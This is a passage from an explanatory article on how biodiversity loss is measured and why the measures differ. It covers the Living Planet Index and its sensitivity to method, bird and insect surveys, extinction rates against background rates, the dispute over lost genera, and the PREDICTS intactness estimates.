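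### How far the result depends on the method

The size of the decline depends heavily on which data are included and how they are weighted. The rows below come from different editions of the database, so figures are comparable only within the same group of rows.

| Calculation | Average decline |
|---|---|
| **2026 edition** | |
| As published | 73% |
| Without the most extreme 10% of rises and falls | 64% |
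| Without populations that have less than 10 years of data | 40% |
| **Toszogyova and colleagues** | |
| ZSL's method | 67% |
| Without counts of zero | 48% |
| **McRae and colleagues, 1970–2012** | |
| Weighted by number of species | 58% |
| Without these weights | 20% |

#### Extreme populations

A geometric mean is sensitive to a few very steep falls. If nine populations stay the same and one loses 99% of its animals, the mean falls by 37%. *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) found that less than 3% of populations accounted for the decline of more than 50% in an earlier version of the index. Without those populations, the global trend became an increase. Robin Freeman, a co-author, also works on the index at ZSL.

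Removing only the steepest falls is a one-sided test because it always raises the average. Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, also took account of the fastest-growing populations and found the decline almost unchanged. ZSL now checks every edition by removing both extremes. Removing the most extreme 2.5% or 5% makes little difference, and removing 10% still gives the 64% decline shown in the table.

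This addresses only the first result in the 2020 paper. Leung and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate extreme populations from ordinary ones within each combination of region and animal group. About 1% of populations were in extreme decline and 0.4% in extreme growth. The remaining 98.6% showed no average trend worldwide, even with extreme growth set aside as well as extreme decline. Much the same counts can therefore produce either no average trend or a decline of more than 60%, depending on the model.

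Even on the more favourable reading, losses are serious in some places. Strong decline was highly certain in three of the groups, all in the Indo-Pacific, and less certain in seven more, mostly reptiles and amphibians. *All is not lost for biodiversity*, a summary for general readers by Leung and Hargreaves, estimates that up to 87% of populations in such groups could be in strong decline, compared with about 15% in the largely stable groups.

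#### Counts of zero

The yearly change is calculated from the logarithm of a ratio between two counts, which doesn't work if either count is zero. When a series contains a zero, ZSL adds 1% of the population's average to every count in it. For a population that averages 100, a drop from 100 to 0 becomes a drop from 101 to 1, or about 99%. The 1% is arbitrary. Adding 0.1% instead would make the drop 99.9%, which is about 50% larger on the logarithmic scale.

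This matters mainly because more series end with a zero than begin with one. Researchers rarely start monitoring a place that has no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the decline shrank from 63% to 29% on land and from 82% to 63% in fresh water, but hardly changed at sea. Some margins of error became wide enough to include no decline.

Deinet and colleagues reply that they enter a zero only if someone looked for the species and found none, although they accept that observers sometimes miss animals that are there. Some zeros are real local extinctions, and removing them understates the decline. Dropping the zero from counts of 100, 40 and 0 makes a population that died out look like one that fell by 60%. Toszogyova and colleagues would analyse extinctions separately, which seems the better solution, but their corrected index on its own leaves them out.

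#### Series with few counts

Populations with only a few counts tend to decline more than those with many. Toszogyova and colleagues calculated that leaving out series with just two counts reduced the decline by 14 percentage points. The number of counts affects the result more than the number of years they span. In ZSL's 2024 tests, leaving out series that covered less than five years changed the result by 7 points and leaving out those that covered less than ten changed it by 4, while requiring more counts had a stronger effect.

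Toszogyova and colleagues attribute part of this to counting errors. If a stable population has three animals, one pair of surveys might record 3 and then 5, and another 3 and then 1. The errors are equally large, but the counts change by factors of 5/3 and 1/3, whose geometric mean is about 0.75. The index would therefore show the stable population falling by about 25%.

The example works only because the first count is correct both times. If first counts are wrong as often as second ones, 5 followed by 3 will be as common as 3 followed by 5, and the errors will cancel out on average. A bias will remain only if something else makes first counts too high. This could happen because ecologists tend to begin work where a species is already well established, so later counts are more likely to be lower.

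The declines in these series may also be real. Many of the series cover amphibians and other animals that researchers seldom monitor, and these may be doing worse than the birds and mammals with long records. ZSL notes that excluding all populations with two counts would remove a study of 42 species of African savanna raptors from the index. Requiring at least ten counts would have removed 59% of the populations in the 2024 edition. The 40% decline in the table describes a smaller and better-studied set of animals, so it is not a corrected version of the 73%.

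#### The viper and the weights

Sparse data from the 1970s affect the index particularly strongly. In the version that Toszogyova and colleagues examined, a single declining population of vipers represented all reptiles and amphibians on land in the Palearctic from 1974 to 1977. Removing those four records changed the final index for all land animals in the realm from 0.83, a fall of 17%, to 1.72, a rise of 72%. ZSL has since excluded this population from the global index, but other groups still depend on one or two populations in some early years.

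Well-monitored birds and mammals in Europe and North America had far more influence on the index before ZSL began weighting it by number of species. But the weights also give great influence to very small samples. In 2017 the database covered 68% of bird species in the Nearctic, which includes most of North America, but only 18 of the 2,480 known reptile and amphibian species in sub-Saharan Africa. The weighted index uses trends in those 18 species to represent all 2,480.

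For 1970–2012, weighting turned a 15% rise on land into a 38% fall, and a 12% rise at sea into a 36% fall. Without weights, the places with the most biologists determine the result, so the unweighted version isn't neutral. McRae and colleagues conclude that species with poorer data may be declining faster. That is plausible, since forest clearance since 1970 has been heaviest in the tropics, but 18 species are weak evidence for it.

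Calculations cannot correct for animals that nobody counted. If a company turned a forest into a plantation before any biologist visited it, the database does not include the loss of its wildlife. The 2017 study also found that 63% of the land sites were in protected areas, compared with an expected 13%, which probably makes the decline look smaller than it is. Researchers often choose species because they are at risk, which could have the opposite effect. Toszogyova and colleagues accept that even an index without mathematical errors could be too high or too low.

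### North American birds

Standardised surveys avoid several of these problems. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025) explains that most other indices of this type use national monitoring schemes, while the Living Planet Index collects whatever scientists and governments have published. In the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which began in 1966, volunteers drive fixed routes of about 40 km and, at each of 50 stops, record every bird they see or hear in three minutes. They count both common and rare species, in ordinary countryside as well as reserves.

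*Decline of the North American avifauna* (2019), by Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues, used this survey and several others to estimate the population of each of 529 bird species in the United States and Canada, and how it had changed. Together, these species had lost 2.9 billion birds since 1970, or 29% of a total of about 10 billion. Unlike the 73%, this is a loss of individual animals. Weather radar, which also detects birds migrating at night, supported the finding. It showed that the mass of spring migrants fell by about 14% between 2007 and 2017.

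Most of the loss was among common birds. Twelve families, including sparrows, warblers and blackbirds, accounted for more than 90% of it. Grassland birds declined by 53%, while wetland birds increased. About 57% of species declined, compared with half of the populations in the Living Planet Index. The trends are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because estimating the continental population from roadside counts requires assumptions about how many birds the observers missed.

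Johnston, Rodewald and colleagues (2025), in *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant*, used millions of birdwatchers' checklists to map changes in 495 species between 2007 and 2021. Three-quarters of the species declined overall. For 83% of species, the decline was steeper where the species was most common. Yet nearly every species was also increasing somewhere, which a continental total cannot show.

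### Insects

Long records of insect numbers are rare. The best-known comes from amateur entomologists in Germany who caught flying insects in tent-shaped nets and weighed them. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017) reported in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass in protected areas* that the average catch at 63 sites fell by 76% between 1989 and 2016. Most of the sites lay in reserves surrounded by farmland, so clearance of the sites themselves cannot explain the fall.

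However, the entomologists sampled 37 of the 63 sites in only one year. The trend therefore comes largely from comparing different places in different years, with statistical adjustments for habitat and weather. Müller, Hothorn and colleagues (2023), in *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years*, found high catches again in 2022 and attributed much of the earlier fall to a run of unfavourable weather. If they are right, the German series is a poor measure of long-term loss, though one good year does not rule out an underlying decline.

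*Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, 2020) combined 166 surveys from 1,676 sites. Land insects declined by about 9% a decade, far more slowly than in the German traps, while freshwater insects increased by about 11%. Critics objected that some of the freshwater sites were recovering from earlier disturbance, and that polluted water can also hold more insects if a few tolerant species multiply. Most of the data came from Europe and North America. A later study by van Klink's group found that the land insects that had once been most common declined most steeply, much as in North American birds.

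In *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century*, Edwards, Zipkin and colleagues (2025) combined records of 12.6 million butterflies from 35 monitoring programmes. The total number of butterflies fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020, and 13 times as many species declined as increased.

### The series on a common scale

The periods differ in length, so the table converts each result into an average change per decade.

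| Series | What it measures | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Living Planet Index, world | average vertebrate population | −22% |
| The same, populations with at least 10 years of data | average vertebrate population | −9% |
| Living Planet Index, North America | average vertebrate population | −6% |
| North American birds | total number | −7% |
| German traps | mass of flying insects | −41% |
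| Land insects, 166 surveys combined with freshwater | abundance | −9% |
| Freshwater insects, same study | abundance | +11% |
| United States butterflies | total number | −12% |

The index agrees best with the other series where the data are good. Its figure for North America is close to the figure for the continent's birds, but this is partly luck. The index figure is an average over all vertebrate groups, while the bird figure is a total, and the index's 2024 edition gave a steeper decline. Nearly all the series for land animals show declines, most of them between 6% and 12% a decade.

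The largest disagreement is over fresh water, where the index falls more steeply than in the other two systems but the insect surveys show a rise. Both could be correct, because cleaner rivers in Europe and North America probably helped insects there, while dams and fishing have continued to harm fish, and many of the freshwater vertebrates weighted heavily in the index live in the tropics. The global decline of 22% a decade also depends largely on tropical animals, which have no survey comparable to the one for North American birds.

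## Records of extinct species and the rate of loss

Most population counts begin in 1970 or later, but records of extinct species go back to about 1500 and cover remote islands and lakes where nobody has ever run a monitoring scheme. The main source is the IUCN's Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction.

### From last sighting to official extinction

IUCN assessors list a species as Extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last member has died. The rules call for exhaustive surveys throughout the species' former range, at suitable times of day and year, and over a period that fits its life cycle. However, Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, note that Red List entries mention a search for only about 45% of extinct species, and that about half of the entries state how long the species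 had been missing.

If doubt remains about whether a species is extinct, it stays listed as Critically Endangered with the label "possibly extinct". One example in Doreen Fräßdorf's *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026) is the Galilean loach, a small fish that lived only in Lake Muzayrib in Syria. Biologists last recorded it in 2008, and groundwater pumping dried out almost the whole lake between 2016 and 2018. Species that survive only in captivity or cultivation have a separate category, Extinct in the Wild.

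Assessors are cautious about declaring a species extinct because doing so too early could end the protection of one that still exists. Even so, they sometimes reverse a decision. In July 2026, the IUCN took a rediscovered Californian fly off the list of extinct species, along with a snail from Lake Dojran in the Balkans whose shells had turned up again in 2009 and 2012.

This caution makes confirmation slow. Nobody has recorded the slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that bred in western Siberia, since 1995, but the IUCN did not declare it extinct until October 2025, according to *IUCN Red List 2025*. Most of the 15 animals added to the list in July 2026 had also been gone for decades. One, a moth from the Azores, is known from a single specimen collected in 1903. Three others, small Australian marsupials called mulgaras, had no scientific name until 2023, at least 58 years after anyone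 last collected them. Confirmation took ten years even for Parreys' thermal snail, whose extinction was well documented. The warm-spring lake in Romania that was its only home dried up almost completely in 2014, and the last captive snail died in 2016.

The Red List listed 935 species as extinct in October 2025 and about 950 after the July 2026 update. After another update on 3 December 2026, it covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Threatened species are those classed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered.

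IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports 48,646 threatened species, almost 2,000 more than 14 months earlier. But the IUCN also assessed many more species in that time, and the share that were threatened stayed at 28%. The increase is therefore not evidence that the outlook for wildlife worsened.

The IUCN has never assessed about 91% of the roughly 2 million species that scientists have named. Most of the gaps are among small animals. Wiens and Saban found that the IUCN had assessed at least one species in 86% to 100% of genera (groups of closely related species) in the main vertebrate groups, but in only 32% of plant genera, 10% of mollusc genera and 3% of arthropod genera.

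### Extinctions per million species-years

A count of lost species means little without the number of species that could have died out and the time they had to do so. Researchers therefore use extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), the number of extinctions expected if a million species were watched for one year:

E/MSY = extinctions ÷ (number of species × years) × 1,000,000

About 6,000 mammal species over 500 years make 3 million species-years. If 113 species died out in that time, the rate is 113 ÷ 3, or about 38 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Counts of lost mammals vary, partly because taxonomists keep splitting old species into several new ones, as they did with the mulgaras. Andermann and colleagues counted 80 losses since 1500, which gives about 27 E/MSY.

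The measured extinction rate is usually given as a multiple of the background rate, which is the rate at which species died out before human influence, outside mass extinctions. Two common estimates of the background rate are 2 and 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

| Mammals lost since 1500 | Rate (E/MSY) | Multiple of a background of 2 | Multiple of a background of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
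| 80 | 27 | 13 | 270 |
| 113 | 38 | 19 | 380 |

The choice of background changes the answer twentyfold, while the choice between these two counts changes it by about 40%.

Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015) used a background rate of 2 extinctions per million species-years in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*. They took it from a study of mammal fossils by Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011), *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* Palaeontologists can calculate such a rate by counting the species that disappear from the fossil record during an interval and dividing by the number of species-years in it. The average rate for mammals was about 1.8, which Ceballos and colleagues rounded up. They chose a high background rate so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating how far the present rate exceeds it.

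*Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) bases its estimate of 0.1 E/MSY largely on family trees built from the DNA of living species. These trees show when lineages split. If no species had ever died out, and new ones had formed at a steady rate, the number of branches would grow at a steady rate up to the present. Extinction leaves an apparent surplus of young branches, because the newest species have had little time to disappear. A statistical model estimates the extinction rate from this surplus. The typical estimates for different groups of plants and animals ranged from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY. De Vos and colleagues also found no sign of a widespread decline in the number of species before humans, which suggests that new species had formed faster than old ones died out.

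Both methods have weaknesses. Different combinations of new species and extinctions can produce the same tree of living species, so the tree alone may not reveal how many died out. Fossils are direct evidence of extinction, but many studies can identify them only to genus or family. Andermann and colleagues point out that this underestimates the extinction rate for species, because a genus survives until its last species dies out.

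At a background rate of 2 E/MSY, the average species lasts 500,000 years, and at 0.1 it lasts 10 million. Mammal species in the fossil record typically last one to a few million years, so the background rate for mammals is probably between these two estimates. If the average lifespan were one million years, the background rate would be 1 E/MSY, and the present rate would be 27 to 38 times as high.

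Wiens and Saban also note that extinction rates can be much higher when measured over short periods than over long ones. At 2 E/MSY, a group of 5,000 species loses one species a century on average. The decade in which that species dies out has a rate of 20 E/MSY, and the other nine have a rate of zero. A fossil average over a million years hides any short bursts of extinction, so it cannot rule out an earlier 500-year period as bad as the last one. But chance alone could hardly explain the mammal losses, because the expected number in 500 years is six at the higher background rate and less than one at the lower.

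### A peak about a century ago

Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed when, where and why 912 plant and animal species died out over the last 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that most of them lived only on isolated islands, such as those of Hawaii. The most common cause of extinction there was invasive species, including rats, pigs and goats that people had brought with them. On continents, most of the extinct species lived in fresh water, and the leading cause was habitat loss. Extinctions were most common among molluscs and vertebrates, and relatively rare among plants and arthropods.

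Extinction rates among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago and have fallen since. Saban and Wiens found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions over the last 200 years. Wiens attributes the slowdown partly to conservation work. Another possible reason is that the most vulnerable species, such as flightless island birds preyed on by rats, died out first.

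Saban and Wiens warn against projecting these losses into the future. Most of the extinct species were island animals wiped out by invasive species, whereas most threatened species today live on the mainland and face habitat loss. Past extinctions also poorly predict which groups are now most at risk. The warning applies to optimistic projections as much as to alarming ones, because a falling rate of island extinctions is little reason to expect fewer extinctions among rainforest animals. Saban told Stolte that biodiversity loss is "a huge problem right now" and may not yet have had its full effects.

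*Circling the drain* describes an acceleration instead. Of the 338 vertebrate species recorded as extinct since 1500, close to 60% disappeared in the last 120 years, a yearly rate about five times that of the previous four centuries. However, those 120 years begin shortly after 1900, near the peak that Saban and Wiens found, so the rate could have fallen during the period even though its average was high.

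Slow confirmation could also create a false decline in the extinction rate. Studies usually date an extinction by the last record of the species, so the figures for recent decades stay incomplete until later extinctions are confirmed. Of the 15 animals that the IUCN added in July 2026, at least ten were still alive after 1910, so they raise the counts for the decades after the apparent peak. Wiens and Saban argue in their study of genera that the slowdown has lasted more than a century, too long for delays alone to explain. They also tested this by adding 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct. Those genera disappeared fastest in the 1960s, but the combined figures still peaked around 1900. This is good evidence for birds and mammals, which many people look for, but it's weaker for insects and snails because decades can pass before a specialist returns to the place where a species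 was found.

### Unrecorded invertebrates

Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, argue that the Red List misses nearly all extinctions because it covers most birds and mammals but very few invertebrates. They estimated the losses among molluscs, including species that experts believe extinct but the IUCN has not assessed, and extrapolated to all other species. They concluded that 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species (7.5% to 13%) may have died out since 1500. Even the low estimate is more than 160 times the 912 in Saban and Wiens's study. Over 500 years, the rate is 150–260 E/MSY, a range that *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* also cites.

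Cowie and colleagues call the extrapolation bold. Many land snail species live on a single island or hillside, which makes them easy to wipe out, but most insects have larger ranges. Wiens and Saban found that 0.77% of the mollusc genera assessed by the IUCN had died out, compared with 0.16% of the insect genera. If species follow the same pattern, molluscs are a poor guide to insects, which make up about half of all known species.

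The IUCN's insect data may exaggerate the losses. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera in which the only species the IUCN had assessed was extinct, although other species in the genus, sometimes hundreds, were alive. This suggests that assessors gave priority to insects already known to be extinct. But the data still leave out species that died out before anyone described them.

The December 2026 update included the first comprehensive assessment of freshwater molluscs, which covered 5,586 species and found 44% threatened, with water extraction and drought among the causes, as Nitnaware reports in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*. News reports differ on the share already extinct, with Tierwelt putting it at 4% and Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026) at 2.2%. Both figures are well below Cowie and colleagues' range,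 though they include only confirmed extinctions and leave out land snails. They are also several times higher than the 0.4% for other freshwater animals, so the Red List did miss a badly affected group until this assessment.

The true number of extinctions is between 950, the number confirmed, and 260,000. It is almost certainly in the thousands at least, but no current method can narrow the range much further.

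### Habitat area and delayed extinction

Another objection to using past extinctions as a measure of loss is that some living species have too little habitat left to survive. Ecologists estimate how many with the species-area relation:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant that depends on the region and the group of animals, and z describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. For islands, z is often about 0.25.

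For example, with c at 20 and z at 0.25, a forest of 10,000 km² has 20 × 10,000^0.25 = 200 species. If people clear nine-tenths of it, the remaining 1,000 km² can support 20 × 1,000^0.25, or about 112 species. The formula predicts that the other 88, or 44%, will eventually disappear. With z at 0.15, which is more typical of areas within a continent, the loss would be 29%.

These species don't all disappear at once. Suppose 20 of the 88 lived only in the part that people cleared. Those 20 die out immediately, but the other 68 have some forest left and decline slowly, through inbreeding, bad years and chance. Those 68 are the forest's extinction debt. If half of the remaining species in the debt die out every 50 years, 34 will still be there 50 years after the clearing. A count of extinctions in the first year would include less than a quarter of the eventual loss.

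*Circling the drain* cites an estimate for birds that is intended to include such delays. Researchers modelled how species move from one Red List category to the next as their condition worsens. The resulting "effective" extinction rate was six times the rate observed since 1500. This kind of model assumes that species will keep declining as they have recently, which conservation could prevent.

The species-area relation can also overstate extinctions. In *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), He and Hubbell explain that a species is found when one individual is seen but goes extinct only when every individual is gone. A survey that expands outward from one point may first find a bird species after covering 10 km², but clearing those 10 km² will not make the bird extinct if it also lives elsewhere.

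The arrangement of the remaining habitat matters for the same reason. Ten forested valleys of equal size might each have a frog species found nowhere else. Clearing nine valleys completely would wipe out nine species, but clearing nine-tenths of every valley would leave all ten alive, at least for a while. The usual formula gives the same answer for both cases because the area lost is the same. It also treats cleared land as useless to wildlife, although some forest species can live in orchards or hedges.

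Forest birds in eastern North America provide a well-known test. Settlers cleared about half the forest, which should eliminate 16% of species if z is 0.25. The region had about 160 forest bird species, so a simple calculation predicts about 26 extinctions. Only four species died out. Pimm and Askins (1995), in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America*, point out that most of these birds also lived elsewhere. Only 28 were largely confined to the region, and 16% of 28 is between four and five, close to the actual number. Hunting played a large part in the extinction of one of the four, the passenger pigeon, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

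When fewer species disappear than the formula predicts, the formula may be wrong or the extinctions may be yet to happen. If the prediction has no date, it can't be used to tell which is true. Extinction debt is therefore a good reason to expect further losses, but it is of little use for estimating exactly how many.

### The dispute over lost genera

Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023), in *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, counted genera instead of species. The loss of a genus can remove a branch of evolution with no close living relatives. They found that 73 genera of land vertebrates had died out since 1500, about 35 times as many as the background rate would predict. They described the losses as rapidly accelerating and a threat to civilisation.

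Wiens and Saban repeated the analysis for all plants and animals and found 102 extinct genera, 0.45% of those the IUCN had assessed.

| Group | Extinct genera | Share of assessed genera |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 37 | 1.6% |
| Mammals | 21 | 1.6% |
| Molluscs | 13 | 0.77% |
| Plants | 12 | 0.17% |
| Arthropods | 11 | 0.32% |
| Ray-finned fish | 4 | 0.08% |
| Lizards and snakes | 2 | 0.17% |
| Turtles | 1 | 1.04% |
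| Amphibians | 1 | 0.18% |

The table has 62 genera of land vertebrates, fewer than Ceballos and Ehrlich's 73, partly because Wiens and Saban left out genera with a surviving species. About three-quarters of the 102 genera lived only on islands, although islands have only about a fifth of plant and animal species. Ten families also died out, all of them island birds or mammals.

The two teams disagree about whether extinctions are accelerating largely because they plotted different things. Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted the running total of lost genera by century. If four successive periods have 5, 4, 3 and 2 extinctions, the running total goes from 5 to 9, 12 and 14, so it keeps rising even though extinctions are becoming rarer. Wiens and Saban counted the losses in each period separately. By century, these also rose, from low numbers before 1800 to a maximum in the 1900s. By decade, they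 were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s and have declined since. Wiens and Saban's method is better for this question, because acceleration means that the number of losses per period is rising.

The number of extinct genera partly depends on how taxonomists group species. Birds average 4.6 species per genus and amphibians 14.5, so a typical bird genus disappears after far fewer extinctions than a typical amphibian genus. About 80% of the extinct genera had only one species to begin with.

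Wiens and Saban are less convincing against the claim that losses far exceed the background rate, because a group can lose only 1.6% of its genera in 500 years and still be losing them dozens of times faster than normal. They object to comparing rates over such different lengths of time, but they agree that recent rates should be higher than those before human influence. On the threat to civilisation, they note that Ceballos and Ehrlich gave no evidence linking the lost genera to human survival. The loss of a bird from one remote island, for example, is unlikely to affect the world's food supply.

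### What a sixth mass extinction would require

*Circling the drain* defines a mass extinction as the loss of at least 76% of species. Five such events have occurred in the last 550 million years. Recorded extinctions since 1500 are far below that threshold, at about 2% of mammal species and about 0.5% of all assessed species. Including prehistoric extinctions raises the mammal figure to about 6%. If every threatened species on the Red List also died out, the total loss would be about 29% of assessed species.

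People who say that a sixth mass extinction has begun are therefore making a prediction. At a constant 38 E/MSY, mammals would need about 38,000 years to lose 76% of their species, which is very short by geological standards. Barnosky and colleagues calculated that if all threatened species died out within a century and the same rate then continued, mammals, birds and amphibians would each lose three-quarters of their species within about 240 to 540 years. Both calculations assume a constant rate of loss, which Saban and Wiens warn against doing.

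Wiens and Saban add that a mass extinction should affect most kinds of life, whereas the recorded losses of genera are concentrated in birds and mammals. Comparison with the past is difficult because palaeontologists measure ancient mass extinctions mainly from shelled sea animals, few of which the IUCN has assessed. The present record shows a rate of extinction well above normal, but it does not show a mass extinction and is not enough to determine whether one has started.

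### Few extinctions and large declines

Mammals lost about 2% of their species over 500 years, but the total mass of wild land mammals fell by about 60% after 1850. More than half of all bird species are declining, according to the IUCN, but nearly all of them will still be listed as living for a long time.

The number of threatened species also leaves out much of this decline. The numbat, a small striped marsupial that eats termites, once lived across much of southern Australia. Foxes and cats had reduced it to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s, and there are now 2,000 to 3,000. Fräßdorf notes that the species occupies about 0.04% of its original range. In July 2026 the IUCN moved it from Endangered to Near Threatened, so it no longer counts as a threatened species.

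This is correct because the Red List measures the risk of extinction, and that risk has fallen. When the IUCN judges a species by its decline, it looks back over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For the long-lived sei whale, the comparison goes back to 1956, and Hooray News reports that the population is still 50% to 70% below its level then. The numbat lives only a few years, so the period covers its recovery but not its earlier collapse.

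## Comparisons between used and protected places, and populations that recovered

Numbat numbers have risen since the 1970s, but the counts alone do not show why. People may have helped by controlling foxes, the weather may have improved, or later surveys may have been more thorough. To find the cause of a rise or a decline, ecologists compare affected places or populations with similar ones that people left alone.

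### How the comparisons work

Suppose loggers work in one forest and stay out of a similar forest nearby, and biologists count the monkeys in both.

| | Logged forest | Unlogged forest |
|---|---|---|
| Before logging | 100 | 80 |
| After logging | 60 | 72 |

The logged forest lost 40% of its monkeys, but the unlogged forest lost 10% in the same period, perhaps to disease, so logging probably did not cause the whole fall. Comparing the two forests only after logging gives a difference of 17%, which understates the effect because the logged forest started with more monkeys. Using the before and after counts from both forests solves both problems. The logged forest kept 60% of its monkeys and the unlogged forest kept 90%, so logging left 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%, of the monkeys that would otherwise have been there, a loss of about 33%.

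This calculation still assumes that the two forests would have changed in the same way without logging. In an experiment, researchers can make that more likely by choosing at random which plots to treat, but nobody chooses the sites of farms or national parks that way. Farmers prefer flat, fertile land, and governments often put parks where few people want to farm, so used and protected places tend to differ from the start.

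Most studies also lack counts from before people arrived. Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, collected 2,133 publications that compared affected sites with reference sites. More than 95% compared only the present state of the two groups, and the rest had earlier counts for both.

### Five kinds of human pressure

Keck and colleagues' data cover 97,783 sites, about half of them affected by habitat change, pollution, invasive species, climate change or resource exploitation such as fishing. The publications gave species counts for both affected and unaffected sites in 1,139 comparisons. The natural logarithm of the ratio of affected to unaffected counts averaged −0.181, which means affected sites had about 17% fewer species (95% interval 7% to 25%).

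Pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects. Among animals, reptiles, amphibians and mammals lost a particularly large number of species, according to Brännström and Koechlin's summary for the institutions involved in the study. They explain that vertebrates are more likely to disappear from a site because they usually have smaller populations than invertebrates.

About a third of the studies were experiments in which researchers applied the pressure themselves. These are the best evidence that the pressure caused the loss, but experimenters often apply it at high levels. When a study included low, medium and high levels of a pressure, Keck's team compared only the low and high levels. The 17% is therefore the typical gap between clearly affected and little-affected sites in published research, not the average loss across the planet. The ranking of pressures is also uncertain,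 because there is no common scale for comparing a chemical spill with a degree of warming.

### The PREDICTS comparisons

PREDICTS, a project led by Andy Purvis at the Natural History Museum in London, estimates the average effect of land use on local biodiversity across the world's land. It collects surveys in which biologists recorded species at several sites with different land uses. In *Global effects of land use on local terrestrial biodiversity*, Newbold, Hudson and colleagues (2015) used 11,525 of these sites, with records of 26,953 species. Their statistical model accounted for differences between studies, such as beetle traps in one country and bird counts in another. They then applied the results to maps of land use, human population and roads.

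| Measure at a typical site | Under the worst combination of pressures | World average by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | −76.5% | −13.6% |
| Number of individuals | −39.5% | −10.7% |
| Number of species in samples of equal size | −40.3% | −8.1% |

The last row adjusts for the number of individuals, since a sample with fewer individuals usually contains fewer species. The loss of species is fairly certain, with an interval of 9.1% to 17.8%. The interval for individuals runs from a loss of 23.7% to a gain of 3.8%, so the data do not rule out a stable total.

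Land use and its intensity caused most of the harm, while population density and roads had weaker effects. Young regrowth on cleared land had fewer species than old natural vegetation, but mature regrowth came much closer. The model did not include climate change and covered hunting and invasive species only indirectly, through roads and ease of access.

A 10.7% loss of individuals is far smaller than the 73% average decline in the Living Planet Index, but the two figures measure different things. PREDICTS includes plants and insects as well as vertebrates, and it counts all individuals at a site together, so an increase in one common beetle species can offset the loss of many rarer animals. It also uses present-day natural sites as its baseline, so if hunters have already killed most of the large mammals in a forest, a nearby farm without them will seem to have lost little. Surveys of recently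 cleared sites also miss the extinction debt.

### The Biodiversity Intactness Index

The PREDICTS team also uses its data to calculate the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which estimates how much of the original community of species remains. A score of 100% means the community is essentially intact, and 0% means that none of the species present are native (Purvis, De Palma and colleagues, 2026, *The Biodiversity Intactness Index*). The PREDICTS database has grown to more than 50,000 sites and 75,000 species.

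The index combines two models, one for the number of individuals at a site and one for how closely the mix of species resembles that of natural vegetation. If a field has 80% as many individuals as the nearby forest, and the similarity between the two communities is 60%, the field's intactness is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A site with many animals therefore still scores low if most of them belong to species not found in the natural vegetation.

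Published values of the index vary widely.

| Estimate | Area and year | Intactness |
|---|---|---|
| First global estimate (2016) | world, 2005 | 84.6% |
| The same | tropical and subtropical forest regions, 2005 | 92% |
| De Palma and colleagues | tropical and subtropical forest regions, 2012 | 61.7% |
| Natural History Museum | world, 2020 | 75% |
| Clements and colleagues | sub-Saharan Africa | 76% |

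The first estimate comes from Newbold, Hudson and colleagues, in *Has land use pushed terrestrial biodiversity beyond the planetary boundary?*, and the world figure for 2020 from a Natural History Museum announcement. The two figures for tropical forest regions are only seven years apart but differ by 30 percentage points. De Palma, Hoskins and colleagues (2021), in *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index*, calculated a fall of just 1.9 points between 2001 and 2012, so nearly all of the gap comes from changes in method. The later study used stricter maps of primary forest and a model fitted only to tropical data. It also measured sites against natural vegetation that people hardly used, while the earlier study measured them against all primary vegetation, including forest that people had already degraded. Purvis and colleagues agree that the first estimate understated the losses.

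In *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025) relied on 200 experts on African plants and vertebrates to estimate how each land use affects different groups of species, instead of using a model like that of PREDICTS. They object that global models often fail to distinguish natural rangeland from planted pasture, a serious problem in a region that is mostly rangeland. Intactness averaged 79% on unprotected land that people had not converted, 48% on cropland and 29% on timber plantations.

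Their results vary widely between groups, which the average over all species does not show. Plant-eating mammals over 20 kg retain 20% to 52% of their former numbers, depending on the type of animal, and large predators retain 25% to 51%. Rodents retain 61% to 82%. The index weights every species equally, so the few large mammal species hardly affect the overall 76%.

### What protected areas add

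Clements and colleagues put intactness at 95% on strictly protected land in sub-Saharan Africa. This is weaker evidence for protection than it seems, because the experts used large protected or wilderness areas as their reference for an intact community. Such land would score highly almost by definition. Strictly protected land covers only 6% of the region and holds 7% of its remaining wildlife. Unprotected land that people have not converted holds 84%, so the future of most of the region's wildlife depends on how people use that land.

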